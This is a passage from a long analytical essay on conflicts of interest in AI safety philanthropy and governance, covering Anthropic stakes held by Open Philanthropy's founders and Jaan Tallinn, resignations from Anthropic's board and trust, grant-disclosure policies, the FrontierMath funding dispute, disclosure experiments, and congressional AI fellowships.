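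Bass put the stake at more than $7.7 billion in September 2026. That is close to the $7.8 billion in the last column for May, and he also dated the $500 million to early 2025, so he probably made the same calculation. His figure is possible, but it is three times the figure from the other reading. The New York Times expected the stake to be worth billions, which is consistent with both figures.

Forbes estimated that the Good Ventures Foundation had about $10 billion in November 2025. If the rest of the couple's foundation money stayed at that level and the Anthropic shares were added to it, the shares would make up about 5% of the total at $500 million, 21% at $2.6 billion and 38% at $6.0 billion. On the higher reading, they would make up 44% in May 2026 and 64% by December.

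These figures contradict Bass's strongest claim, that if Anthropic failed, many of the organisations that fund METR would "go under as well". If the shares fell to zero, Good Ventures would still have about $10 billion, and Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion. Bass's claim that the shares already made up most of the portfolio also looks wrong for September, though on the higher reading it could have become true by December.

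A weaker version of his argument is sound. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that foundations must give away 5% of their assets every year. If the nonprofit is a private foundation, it would have to give away about $25 million a year on a $500 million stake and about $300 million on a $6.0 billion stake. The couple gave away just over $600 million in fiscal 2025. A rise in Anthropic's shares could therefore increase their giving by about half, and some of that money would go to groups that advise governments on how to regulate Anthropic.

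The share price is also volatile. It fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached its record eight days later. By the lower estimate, the stake rose from about $3.6 billion to $6.0 billion in that time, a gain equal to nearly four years of the couple's giving at the 2025 rate. Nobody at the foundation would have personally received any of it, but people who plan grants know roughly how much money they have and would find it hard not to notice the change.

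By the National Academies' criteria, the institutional interest became more serious after the transfer, even though the private interest was gone. The couple could not have known how fast the shares would rise, but selling some of the shares now would reduce the problem without giving up the whole gain.

A large foundation would find it hard to avoid owning some Anthropic shares. Intropic, a firm that analyses stock indexes, estimated that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of 2026. Any endowment that holds such a fund will soon own a little of Anthropic. But Anthropic would be one of several thousand companies in the fund, so the holding would be far smaller than a third of the endowment. Few people would think it could sway a grant.

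### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn led the same 2021 investment round in Anthropic and is also one of the largest individual donors to AI safety. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025 and asks outside recommenders to evaluate applicants. He has therefore both invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety, the combination critics objected to in Moskovitz's case.

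Moskovitz invested early, in a round that valued Anthropic at about $550 million before the new money, so each $1 million bought roughly 0.15% of the company. At the listing valuation, that share would be worth about $2.2 billion before dilution. Even after dilution from five years of heavy fundraising, the return would be enormous.

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, and signed its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have slowed Anthropic as well as its rivals, which counts against the idea that he funds safety work to raise the value of his shares in the company. A critic could reply that a pause also protects companies that are already ahead.

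Lead investors often get a board seat or the right to attend board meetings as an observer. Some accounts describe Tallinn as a board member, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named him as the lead investor and did not mention a seat. Directors vote and have a legal duty to the company, so a director who also funded outside scrutiny of it would have conflicting duties. Observers hear the same discussions but have no vote and no such duty.

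Using outside recommenders gives Tallinn some distance from individual grants, which the couple did not get from their transfer. But it does not address private gain, because an investor who gives generously each year still owns the shares he has not given away and can give less the next year.

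## Leaving board seats, trusteeships and grantmaking posts

Selling shares could not have helped everyone the critics named, because some owned none and their conflict of interest came from holding two posts at once. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, could not sell shares that belonged to his wife. People in these positions could stay out of particular decisions, resign, or change jobs.

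### What each step removes

Divestment removes the secondary interest, while leaving a post removes the duty that the interest might distort.

Suppose a grantmaker's wife runs an AI company. If he recuses himself from grants that involve the company, he keeps his job, she keeps her shares, and a colleague makes those decisions. This works when the affected decisions are rare and easy to spot. In AI policy they are common and hard to spot, because a grant to a group that tests models or drafts legislation can matter a great deal to a company that has no part in it, and a grantmaker who recused himself from all such grants would have little left to do.

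If he resigns, he no longer decides any grants, so he can't use them to favour the company. The family's money still depends on the company, and his former colleagues may still ask for his opinion.

A new job brings a new duty, and sometimes a new salary or shares. If he becomes a maths teacher, the conflict ends. If he advises governments on AI, he keeps the same interest, and new people rely on his judgment. If he joins his wife's company, outsiders no longer expect him to be impartial about it, but the financial interest remains.

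### Karnofsky's moves

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. By later accounts, he left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found a competitor. He left two years before Politico's investigation, so his departure could not have been a response to it.

He left Open Philanthropy in stages. He formally stepped down as co-chief executive in July 2023, again before the Politico story, according to *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* (Berger, 2024). He stayed on as director of AI strategy until 2024, when he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. There he planned to study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how to spot them early and what protections they would require.

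Holden Karnofsky gave conflict of interest as one of several reasons for his move in his announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). He no longer did much grantmaking, and he thought people's confusion about this was a significant problem. He wanted to get away from the power that a funder has over the people around him. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were clearer, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. Carnegie appealed to him because it was well outside his usual network.

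He kept one formal tie, saying he would remain on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being". It is unclear whether he gave up the seat when he joined Anthropic the following year, or whether he has any role at Coefficient Giving now. If he stayed on, an Anthropic employee was helping to govern an organisation that recommends grants to Anthropic's outside critics and evaluators.

Resigning could not undo the influence Karnofsky had already had. Moskovitz wrote under the announcement that, without Karnofsky, his and Tuna's giving over the previous fourteen years would have looked very different, particularly on farm animals and AI.

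### His wife's equity and his policy views

Another commenter thought the move made the conflict more alarming, because Karnofsky would now be influencing national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything to reduce the conflict, such as turning equity into cash.

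Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to divest in full. He wrote that the decision was hers, and that giving up all her shares could affect how Anthropic was governed because they carried important voting rights. He also thought full divestment would make little difference, since nobody could call him impartial while he was married to the company's president. In an earlier comment, he had said that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity.

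His last reason is partly right. A sale would not end loyalty to a spouse, but it would remove the financial interest, and someone with both interests has more reason to be biased than someone with only one.

The voting-rights reason has weakened since he gave it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, the seven co-founders control a company that holds one special share. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Daniela Amodei could therefore probably sell or donate most of her ordinary shares without reducing the founders' control.

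The sums involved have also grown. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed her holding on 30 September 2026 as about 241.4 million shares, including some stock options. Before the cost of exercising the options, it was worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and $29.5 billion at the record price on 3 December. She planned to sell about 1.4% of it in the listing. If the pledge applies to the whole holding and she honours it, the family would still have the remaining fifth, worth $4 billion to $6 billion.

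Karnofsky also said in his defence that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect. He did not expect everyone to find this reassuring.

Karnofsky's claim that a strict policy would cost his family money is a reasonable answer to the critics in Politico, who feared that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors. The commenter had the opposite worry, that someone with so much to lose would settle for too little. The claim supports that worry, because the more a strict policy would cost his family, the more reason he has to prefer a mild one. At Carnegie he was promoting a framework in which AI developers agree on warning signs in advance and promise to have protections ready, or to pause until they do. Someone who wants a pause now could see that as a convenient compromise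 for Anthropic. But many people without shares also hold this position, and Karnofsky said that regulation would be necessary and should end up stricter than the companies' own rules.

Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and Karnofsky more or less accepted this. He wrote that his conflict was significant and not going away, and that people would have to decide how to weigh it. He also noted that he would have no authority over grants at Carnegie, only his own time and arguments. This reduced his power, but an adviser whom officials trust can still influence them a lot through argument.

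Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the company had not announced the hire, though he had updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

Once he took the job, nobody could mistake him for an independent scholar. He also gained influence over rules that can require Anthropic to hold back a product, and his household stands to lose a great deal if it does. Every employee with shares has a similar conflict, but few have one as large.

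### Matheny, Christiano and Muehlhauser

The other three departures were from Anthropic's governing bodies. In 2023 the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees could choose some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named five initial trustees, who would serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. Two of them were Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, and Paul Christiano, who had once advised Open Philanthropy.

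Matheny's position drew attention almost at once. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring for AI and biosecurity work, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Matheny had also recommended licensing for AI to the House Science Committee. One of his researchers, Jeff Alstott, had told contacts that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, though he stressed that it was not a RAND report.

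RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said the trusteeship had gone through a conflict-of-interest review and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". He added that RAND's guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

"Disinterested" here means having no stake in Anthropic, so a trustee can be paid and still qualify. Financial Express reported in 2026 that the Trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee, which does not rise with the share price. Nobody had shown that Matheny stood to profit from Anthropic's success. The difficulty was that he helped to choose Anthropic's directors while running an institute that advised the government on regulating AI companies. RAND's defence covered money but did not address this overlap.

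Matheny left the Trust in December 2023, about two months after the Politico story. Anthropic later stated on its website that he left to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy-related initiatives. The timing suggests that the criticism played a part, but the company did not say so. It also did little to publicise his exit. Even people who followed Anthropic's governance closely seem to have missed it until about the end of May 2024, so it could not have reassured them before then.

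Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic gave the new job as the reason and did not mention a conflict. He could hardly have kept both posts, since he would have been a government official working on AI safety while choosing directors for an AI company.

In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser was both Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy and one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, which Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates to 29 May 2024, said Muehlhauser had decided to step down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Commentators at the time understood him to have himself cited a conflict between the board seat and Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy,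 but their account is second-hand, and Anthropic did not mention this reason.

Some people who worry about AI risk thought he should have left his grantmaking post instead of Anthropic's board. They argued that the board seat mattered more and that Open Philanthropy could have replaced him with someone of similar views. One also doubted that the conflict was serious, because Anthropic supported most of the policy work Open Philanthropy funded, such as research on testing models. That is a poor argument for keeping both roles, because critics would see an Anthropic director funding policy work that Anthropic likes as confirmation of the conflict.

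Under one reading of Anthropic's charter, the Trust was due to gain control of Muehlhauser's seat in July 2024 anyway, so he may have given up only a few months on the board.

### Departures within a small field

These resignations meant that after May 2024 no Open Philanthropy grantmaker sat on Anthropic's board, and the head of RAND no longer helped choose its members.

Karnofsky, however, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic after a period at Carnegie, and Joe Carlsmith went directly to Anthropic in November 2025. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of the company's Claude models. Some of this movement is unavoidable, since few people have spent years thinking about catastrophic risks from AI and both organisations want to hire them. But a critic who objected in 2023 to the closeness between Open Philanthropy and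 Anthropic would find that some of Open Philanthropy's former senior staff now work at Anthropic.

Carnegie was less distant from Anthropic than Karnofsky had hoped. In January 2026 its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, six months before he was due to leave Carnegie, according to Anthropic (2026). Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, also became a trustee. His think tank had received several grants from Open Philanthropy, and one of its researchers had advocated licensing for advanced AI. Both men therefore headed policy institutes while serving as trustees, which looks much like the overlap that Matheny resigned to avoid. There may be a good reason to treat the cases differently. Fontaine's institute, for instance, says it takes no institutional positions on policy. But if Anthropic has a general rule about this,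 it has not explained why the rule allowed these two overlaps and not Matheny's.

A resignation can also deprive a board of a director or trustee who understands AI risk and can ask questions that others would not think of. One commentator later argued that losing Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board had destroyed the value of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

The Trust had still not filled Matheny's and Christiano's seats at the end of May 2024. The three remaining trustees came from global health and effective altruist charities. That week Anthropic announced the first director the Trust had chosen, Jay Kreps, who ran a data infrastructure company. Matheny and Christiano might have agreed with the choice, but they were no longer on the Trust to argue for an AI safety specialist.

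The seats matter more now than when they left them, because by spring 2026 Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of Anthropic's board. Since the two men left, the Trust has added Fontaine, Cuéllar and the economist Ben Bernanke. Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, but none of the three is an AI safety researcher. The board's safety and risk committee has no safety researcher either. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

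## Disclosing ties, and what disclosure does to trust

People who kept both a post and a tie that conflicted with it could still disclose the tie. Disclosure doesn't remove the interest or the duty. It helps only if the people who learn of the tie can correct for the interest, which depends on who they are and what they can do.

Funders use the word "disclosure" for three practices. The first is internal, as when a grantmaker tells a manager that an applicant is an old friend. The second is publishing a list of grants. Good Ventures, for instance, lists the $30 million grant to OpenAI on its website, along with the board seat that came with it. The third is telling the public when people on either side of a grant are friends, relatives or housemates. Even if a funder does the first two thoroughly, outsiders will not know that a grantmaker lives with someone at the organisation receiving the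 money.

### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

Open Philanthropy used to disclose relationships in its grant write-ups. Its write-up of the OpenAI grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017) had a short section on them, which is how the public learned about Karnofsky's housemates and his engagement. The organisation generally stopped doing this in August 2017. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* (the version online in April 2024), its thinking about what was worth sharing had changed, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It also took down most of the disclosures it had already published.

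Public disclosure of personal ties therefore shrank six years before Politico's investigation, for reasons unrelated to the critics, and there is no sign that the criticism reversed this.

Open Philanthropy made exceptions where a tie had already been discussed in public, or where readers needed to know about it to understand the grant. The OpenAI page kept its disclosure section. A reader who sees it could easily assume that grants whose pages lack such a section involve no ties. That would be a mistake for any grant after August 2017 and for many older ones.

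The privacy argument is much stronger for a junior grantmaker who once dated someone at a small charity than for a senior executive whose spouse runs an AI company. Open Philanthropy could also have disclosed the kind of tie and the remedy without naming anyone, for example by saying that the investigator had a close relative at the organisation and took no part in the decision.

Open Philanthropy kept internal disclosure throughout. It argued that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would make it pass over some of its best opportunities, because people who know a field well tend to know the people in it. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, online in August 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, online in June 2026, describe the process in more detail.

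| | April 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Grant investigators | Grant investigators keep a list of ties and financial interests; all staff report other conflicts | Same |
| How often | During approval of each grant | At least once a year, and at the start of each grant or renewal | Same |
| Who decides what to do | Whoever approves the grant | The legal team, consulting leadership, requires steps | The legal team, consulting leadership, recommends steps |
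| Board seats | No rule given | No rule given | Discouraged, especially at grantees |
| What the public sees | The rule, and ties in exceptional cases | The rules | The rules |

The yearly list may be older than the page describing it, because the 2024 page was short and linked to a fuller account. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supports the grantmaker financially. Depending on the severity of the conflict, the grantmaker may have to tell the other approvers, accept an independent reviewer or recuse themselves. The change from requiring to recommending may not have softened the policy in practice, because the 2026 text still refers to "required" steps a few lines later.

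Coefficient Giving's published summary now includes a rule on boards, which generally discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards and suggests that they attend as observers or give feedback instead. The rule would discourage a seat like Karnofsky's at OpenAI, which was a nonprofit and a grantee. It does not mention company boards, such as Anthropic's, where Luke Muehlhauser had a seat.

According to both summaries, staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but neither summary names the companies. Because the ban covers only trading, an employee who already held Anthropic shares could apparently keep them if Anthropic is on the list, and might not be free to sell them.

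A more serious gap is that both summaries define a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their work. The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to a nonprofit is no longer anyone's private interest, so under the published rules, a grant to a group that tests Anthropic's models could go through the whole process without anyone declaring that the donors' charitable money gains or loses value with Anthropic.

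### GiveWell's list and the Long-Term Future Fund's draft

GiveWell, by contrast, kept publishing a running list of relationships, *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), which it last updated in May 2025. Some entries are minor, such as one about an employee who rented an apartment from a board member of a charity GiveWell funded.

The list also covers Anthropic. Neil Buddy Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Kanika Bahl runs Evidence Action, both of which receive grants that GiveWell recommends. As of February 2025, Shah and Bahl were also trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Daniela Amodei of Anthropic sits on GiveWell's board and, without a safeguard, could help steer money to their organisations. GiveWell noted that the trustees have no role in choosing Amodei herself as a director, and that she recuses herself from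 board decisions about Shah, Bahl and their organisations.

In June 2024 GiveWell recommended a $15.1 million grant to Shah's organisation for tuberculosis work in India. Shah had been GiveWell's managing director until April 2022. That summer, GiveWell consulted him, as head of the organisation applying, about an earlier grant of $10.4 million.

GiveWell considers ties that appear only on this page relatively unimportant. A critic might consider the Anthropic tie more important, and the disclosure gives them the facts to argue the point. The page also discloses that GiveWell's chief executive sits on Open Philanthropy's board and that an Open Philanthropy programme officer sits on GiveWell's board.

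One reason for the difference is that GiveWell raises money from the public, so its donors need these facts to judge its recommendations. Open Philanthropy mostly advised one couple, who could ask for the facts directly. But the critics in Politico were worried about senators, who weren't donors and had no such access. The excuse is also weaker now that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving, wants other donors.

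The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety, once drafted a policy that favoured publishing conflicts over recusal. A manager who was closely related to an applicant, or in a romantic relationship with one, would have had to stay out of the decision. A manager who shared a house with an applicant, or whose partner worked for one, could still have voted, but the fund would have published the tie. Under that policy, Karnofsky's living arrangements in 2017 would have required a public note but not recusal, which is roughly what happened.

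The managers' reason was that they worked part-time and usually only one or two of them knew enough about a project to judge it. Those managers were also the most likely to know the applicant, so recusal could remove the only informed vote. People who commented on the draft policy thought it too lax. One argued that a recused manager can still share what they know, as a referee does, and that the other managers would then have to examine the grant more carefully.

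EA Funds, which housed the fund, later worked under an interim policy closer to the commenters' view. By default, managers with a conflict were supposed to stay out of both the discussion and the vote, but they didn't have to disclose the conflict publicly. These rules were stricter on recusal than the fund's first proposal, but weaker on disclosure. In practice, conflicted managers often took part anyway, sometimes without voting.

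The managers have since decided to close the fund. They planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money through decisions they would oversee themselves, mainly in Lightcone Commons, a new funding round that one of them had started. They disclosed this in the announcement, and Lightcone waived its 5% in fees on the fund's contribution. Waiving the fees did more than the disclosure because it removed part of the conflict of interest.

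### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and gets most of its listed donations from Open Philanthropy. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until that day.

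In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. More than 60 had contributed, according to The Decoder. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and the contractor said most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch was still finalising that set, so OpenAI had announced o3's score on a test for which it had most of the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score but that Epoch had not yet verified it. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train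 its models on the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch's fuller account made this excuse look weaker. Epoch did need OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. But the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch had told only some of them.

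One commenter on LessWrong objected only to the concealment, not to the money or OpenAI's access. Others objected to the access itself, because a company can use a hard test to decide which experiments to pursue even if it never trains on the answers. Earlier disclosure would have fully resolved the first complaint, but it would have helped with the second only by letting mathematicians refuse to take part.

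Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish its sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* listed every donation of $70,000 or more. The listed donations from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, totalled about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of it given in October 2026. Epoch also listed paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Of the organisations in this account, Epoch is the clearest case of one that disclosed more in response to criticism.

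The page lists no sums for Epoch's company contracts, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI paid for a small or large part of Epoch's budget. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters more. Epoch, which scores AI models, therefore profits when AI companies do well, but it doesn't name the companies it invests in or say how much it has invested.

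### Experiments on advisers who disclose

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off. The usual argument for disclosure is that listeners who know about the conflict will discount the advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play a guessing game with six jars of coins worth $10 to $30 each. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, then guessed its value and earned more for being accurate. Before guessing, they read advice from another student who had examined the jar closely and knew the range of values. One group of advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was too high, and half of their estimators saw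 a note in large type under the advice disclosing this.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
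| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice was $4 higher. The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt less guilty about exaggerating once they had given a warning, an effect the researchers called moral licensing. Advisers may also have exaggerated on purpose to offset the discount they expected.

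After disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, but this was an accident, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses. Individual guesses were further off, and the estimators' loss of earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second experiment, with 261 people, addressed some of this by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote the disclosure by hand. Advice averaged about $204,000 when advisers earned more for accuracy, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had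 before. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments in which the same two mechanisms led advisers to give more biased advice.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, or when listeners can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, objected that those experiments made lying too easy to spot, because advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and advice outside it was plainly dishonest. Real advisers are more often biased without knowing it, and nobody can prove them wrong. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the point is good and applies to AI policy, where an expert can recommend a strict or a mild rule in good faith.

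*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later coin-jar experiment by Deck and Tracy, gave advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Funders face little such competition, because few of their grantees could easily replace them.

The jar experiments resemble a grantmaking office more closely than they resemble Congress. When a grantmaker declares a friendship and the only remedy is to tell the other approvers, they have a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do and a warning that it may be biased. If the experiments carry over, the grantmaker may feel free to push harder for the friend, and the approvers may not discount the recommendation enough. Colleagues who work together for years can notice a pattern in each other's recommendations, which the students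 had little chance to do. Even so, the evidence favours an independent reviewer or recusal, because neither requires the approvers to guess how much to discount.

Congress differs from the coin-jar experiment in several ways. Students who read the disclosure knew that the adviser wanted a high guess. An aide who learns that an expert's funder has a stake in Anthropic can't be sure which way to correct, since either strict or mild rules could help the company. Unlike the students, though, the aide can call someone who disagrees. Many ties are also reported in news articles or on websites but never mentioned in the meeting. An adviser who hasn't warned the listener about a tie, and doesn't think the listener knows of it, has no reason to feel freer to exaggerate.

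Cain and Banker also described experiments in which disclosure pressured listeners to comply. Once an adviser has disclosed an interest, rejecting the advice can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when people could ignore the advice in private, as a Senate aide usually can. A small nonprofit might find it harder to ignore advice privately when its only large donor has just explained its interests.

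### Experiments on readers who learn who paid

Most people encounter these disclosures when reading a report or a test result, rather than when talking to an adviser. The closest evidence comes from doctors reading about drug trials. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named the US National Institutes of Health as the funder, named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, or mentioned no funder.

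BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported that the 269 doctors in a study could tell good trials from bad ones. But they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one, even when the methods were equally good. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, objected that doctors should judge a trial by its design, not its sponsor. The doctors' suspicion had some basis, since company-funded trials report favourable results more often than others, but they also applied it to rigorous trials, where it was least justified.

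Two other studies found little or no effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic on a ten-point scale. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated it 4.64, and those who saw no such statement rated it 4.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results. A three-arm trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

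The difference may be due to what the participants were thinking about. The American doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers wanted to see how funding disclosures affected them, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The Dutch psychiatrists had been told only that the study was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. The two studies also differed in country, specialty and wording, so this explanation is a guess. But it would fit the case of Open Philanthropy, whose note about Karnofsky's household was on its website for years and became a serious problem after journalists wrote about it.

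If that is right, a funding disclosure at the end of a report on AI risk will change few readers' minds until someone tells them to look for it. After that, they may discount careful and careless work alike. An evaluator like METR would lose some trust by disclosing a funder's stake in Anthropic, even if its tests were excellent. That gives organisations a reason to keep quiet, but it is a poor justification, because readers who would trust an evaluator less if they knew its funding are relying on incomplete information.

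The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. A doctor who distrusts a company's trial can look for a government-funded one. In AI safety, the alternative to a report funded by a donor with a stake in an AI company may be one funded by another such donor, or by the company itself. Doctors also know what kind of bias drug companies introduce, because researchers have compared hundreds of company trials with independent ones. No one has made such a comparison for AI policy reports, so readers can't use one to judge how much to discount them.

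These experiments compared people who saw a disclosure with people who saw none. They did not include people who trusted a source first and later found out who had paid, as happened to the FrontierMath mathematicians. Several people on LessWrong wrote that they would find Epoch harder to believe in future, including some who had no objection to OpenAI paying for the work. An organisation deciding whether to publish a tie should therefore weigh the trust it would lose by disclosing now against the trust it would lose if someone else revealed the tie later. Experiments have estimated only the first of these losses.

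## Changes to the fellowships that place staff in government and newsrooms

A placement fellowship pays someone to work full time in an organisation that does not employ them, usually a government office, a think tank or a newsroom. When Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress, two ethics experts told its reporters that fellows should stay away from issues where their backers could gain, and that the public should know who the backers were. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, had already made its most visible changes by then. The same standards can apply to the Tarbell fellowship, which pays journalists to cover AI and drew similar complaints in 2025.

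### Who selects, pays and supervises

Horizon chooses its fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid test. They then train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, learning how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, described the rest of the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Each fellow talks to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon then pays the fellow for a year or two, and the host and fellow decide together what the fellow will work on.

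Horizon's 2027 fellowship offers $78,000 a year to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, according to the announcement reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). An office that hosts a fellow gets an expert without paying the salary. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries in both Congress and federal agencies, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

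The host's supervision limits what a funder can do once a fellow has started work, but it does not affect who is selected. A funder could shape policy without instructing fellows if the programme picked people who already shared the funder's views. Critics therefore cared about how Horizon selected fellows as well as who managed them.

### The Stretton and Skaggs standards

Tim Stretton runs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. Open Philanthropy said on its web page that its fellows would draft legislation and educate lawmakers.

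Taken literally, Stretton's standard would end most such fellowships. Foundations usually pay for experts on subjects they care about, and under it a cancer charity could not send a doctor to help a senator with cancer research funding. A narrower standard that barred only work that could make a backer richer is easier to defend. Horizon failed to meet even that one in 2023, because Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic and Horizon's fellows worked in offices that were writing AI bills.

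David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby group American Israel Public Affairs Committee using an apparently independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

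Skaggs's standard is much less demanding, since a programme can meet it by publishing names. But the programme has to disclose to people who deal with a fellow both that Horizon pays the fellow's salary and who funds Horizon.

### Horizon before and after October 2023

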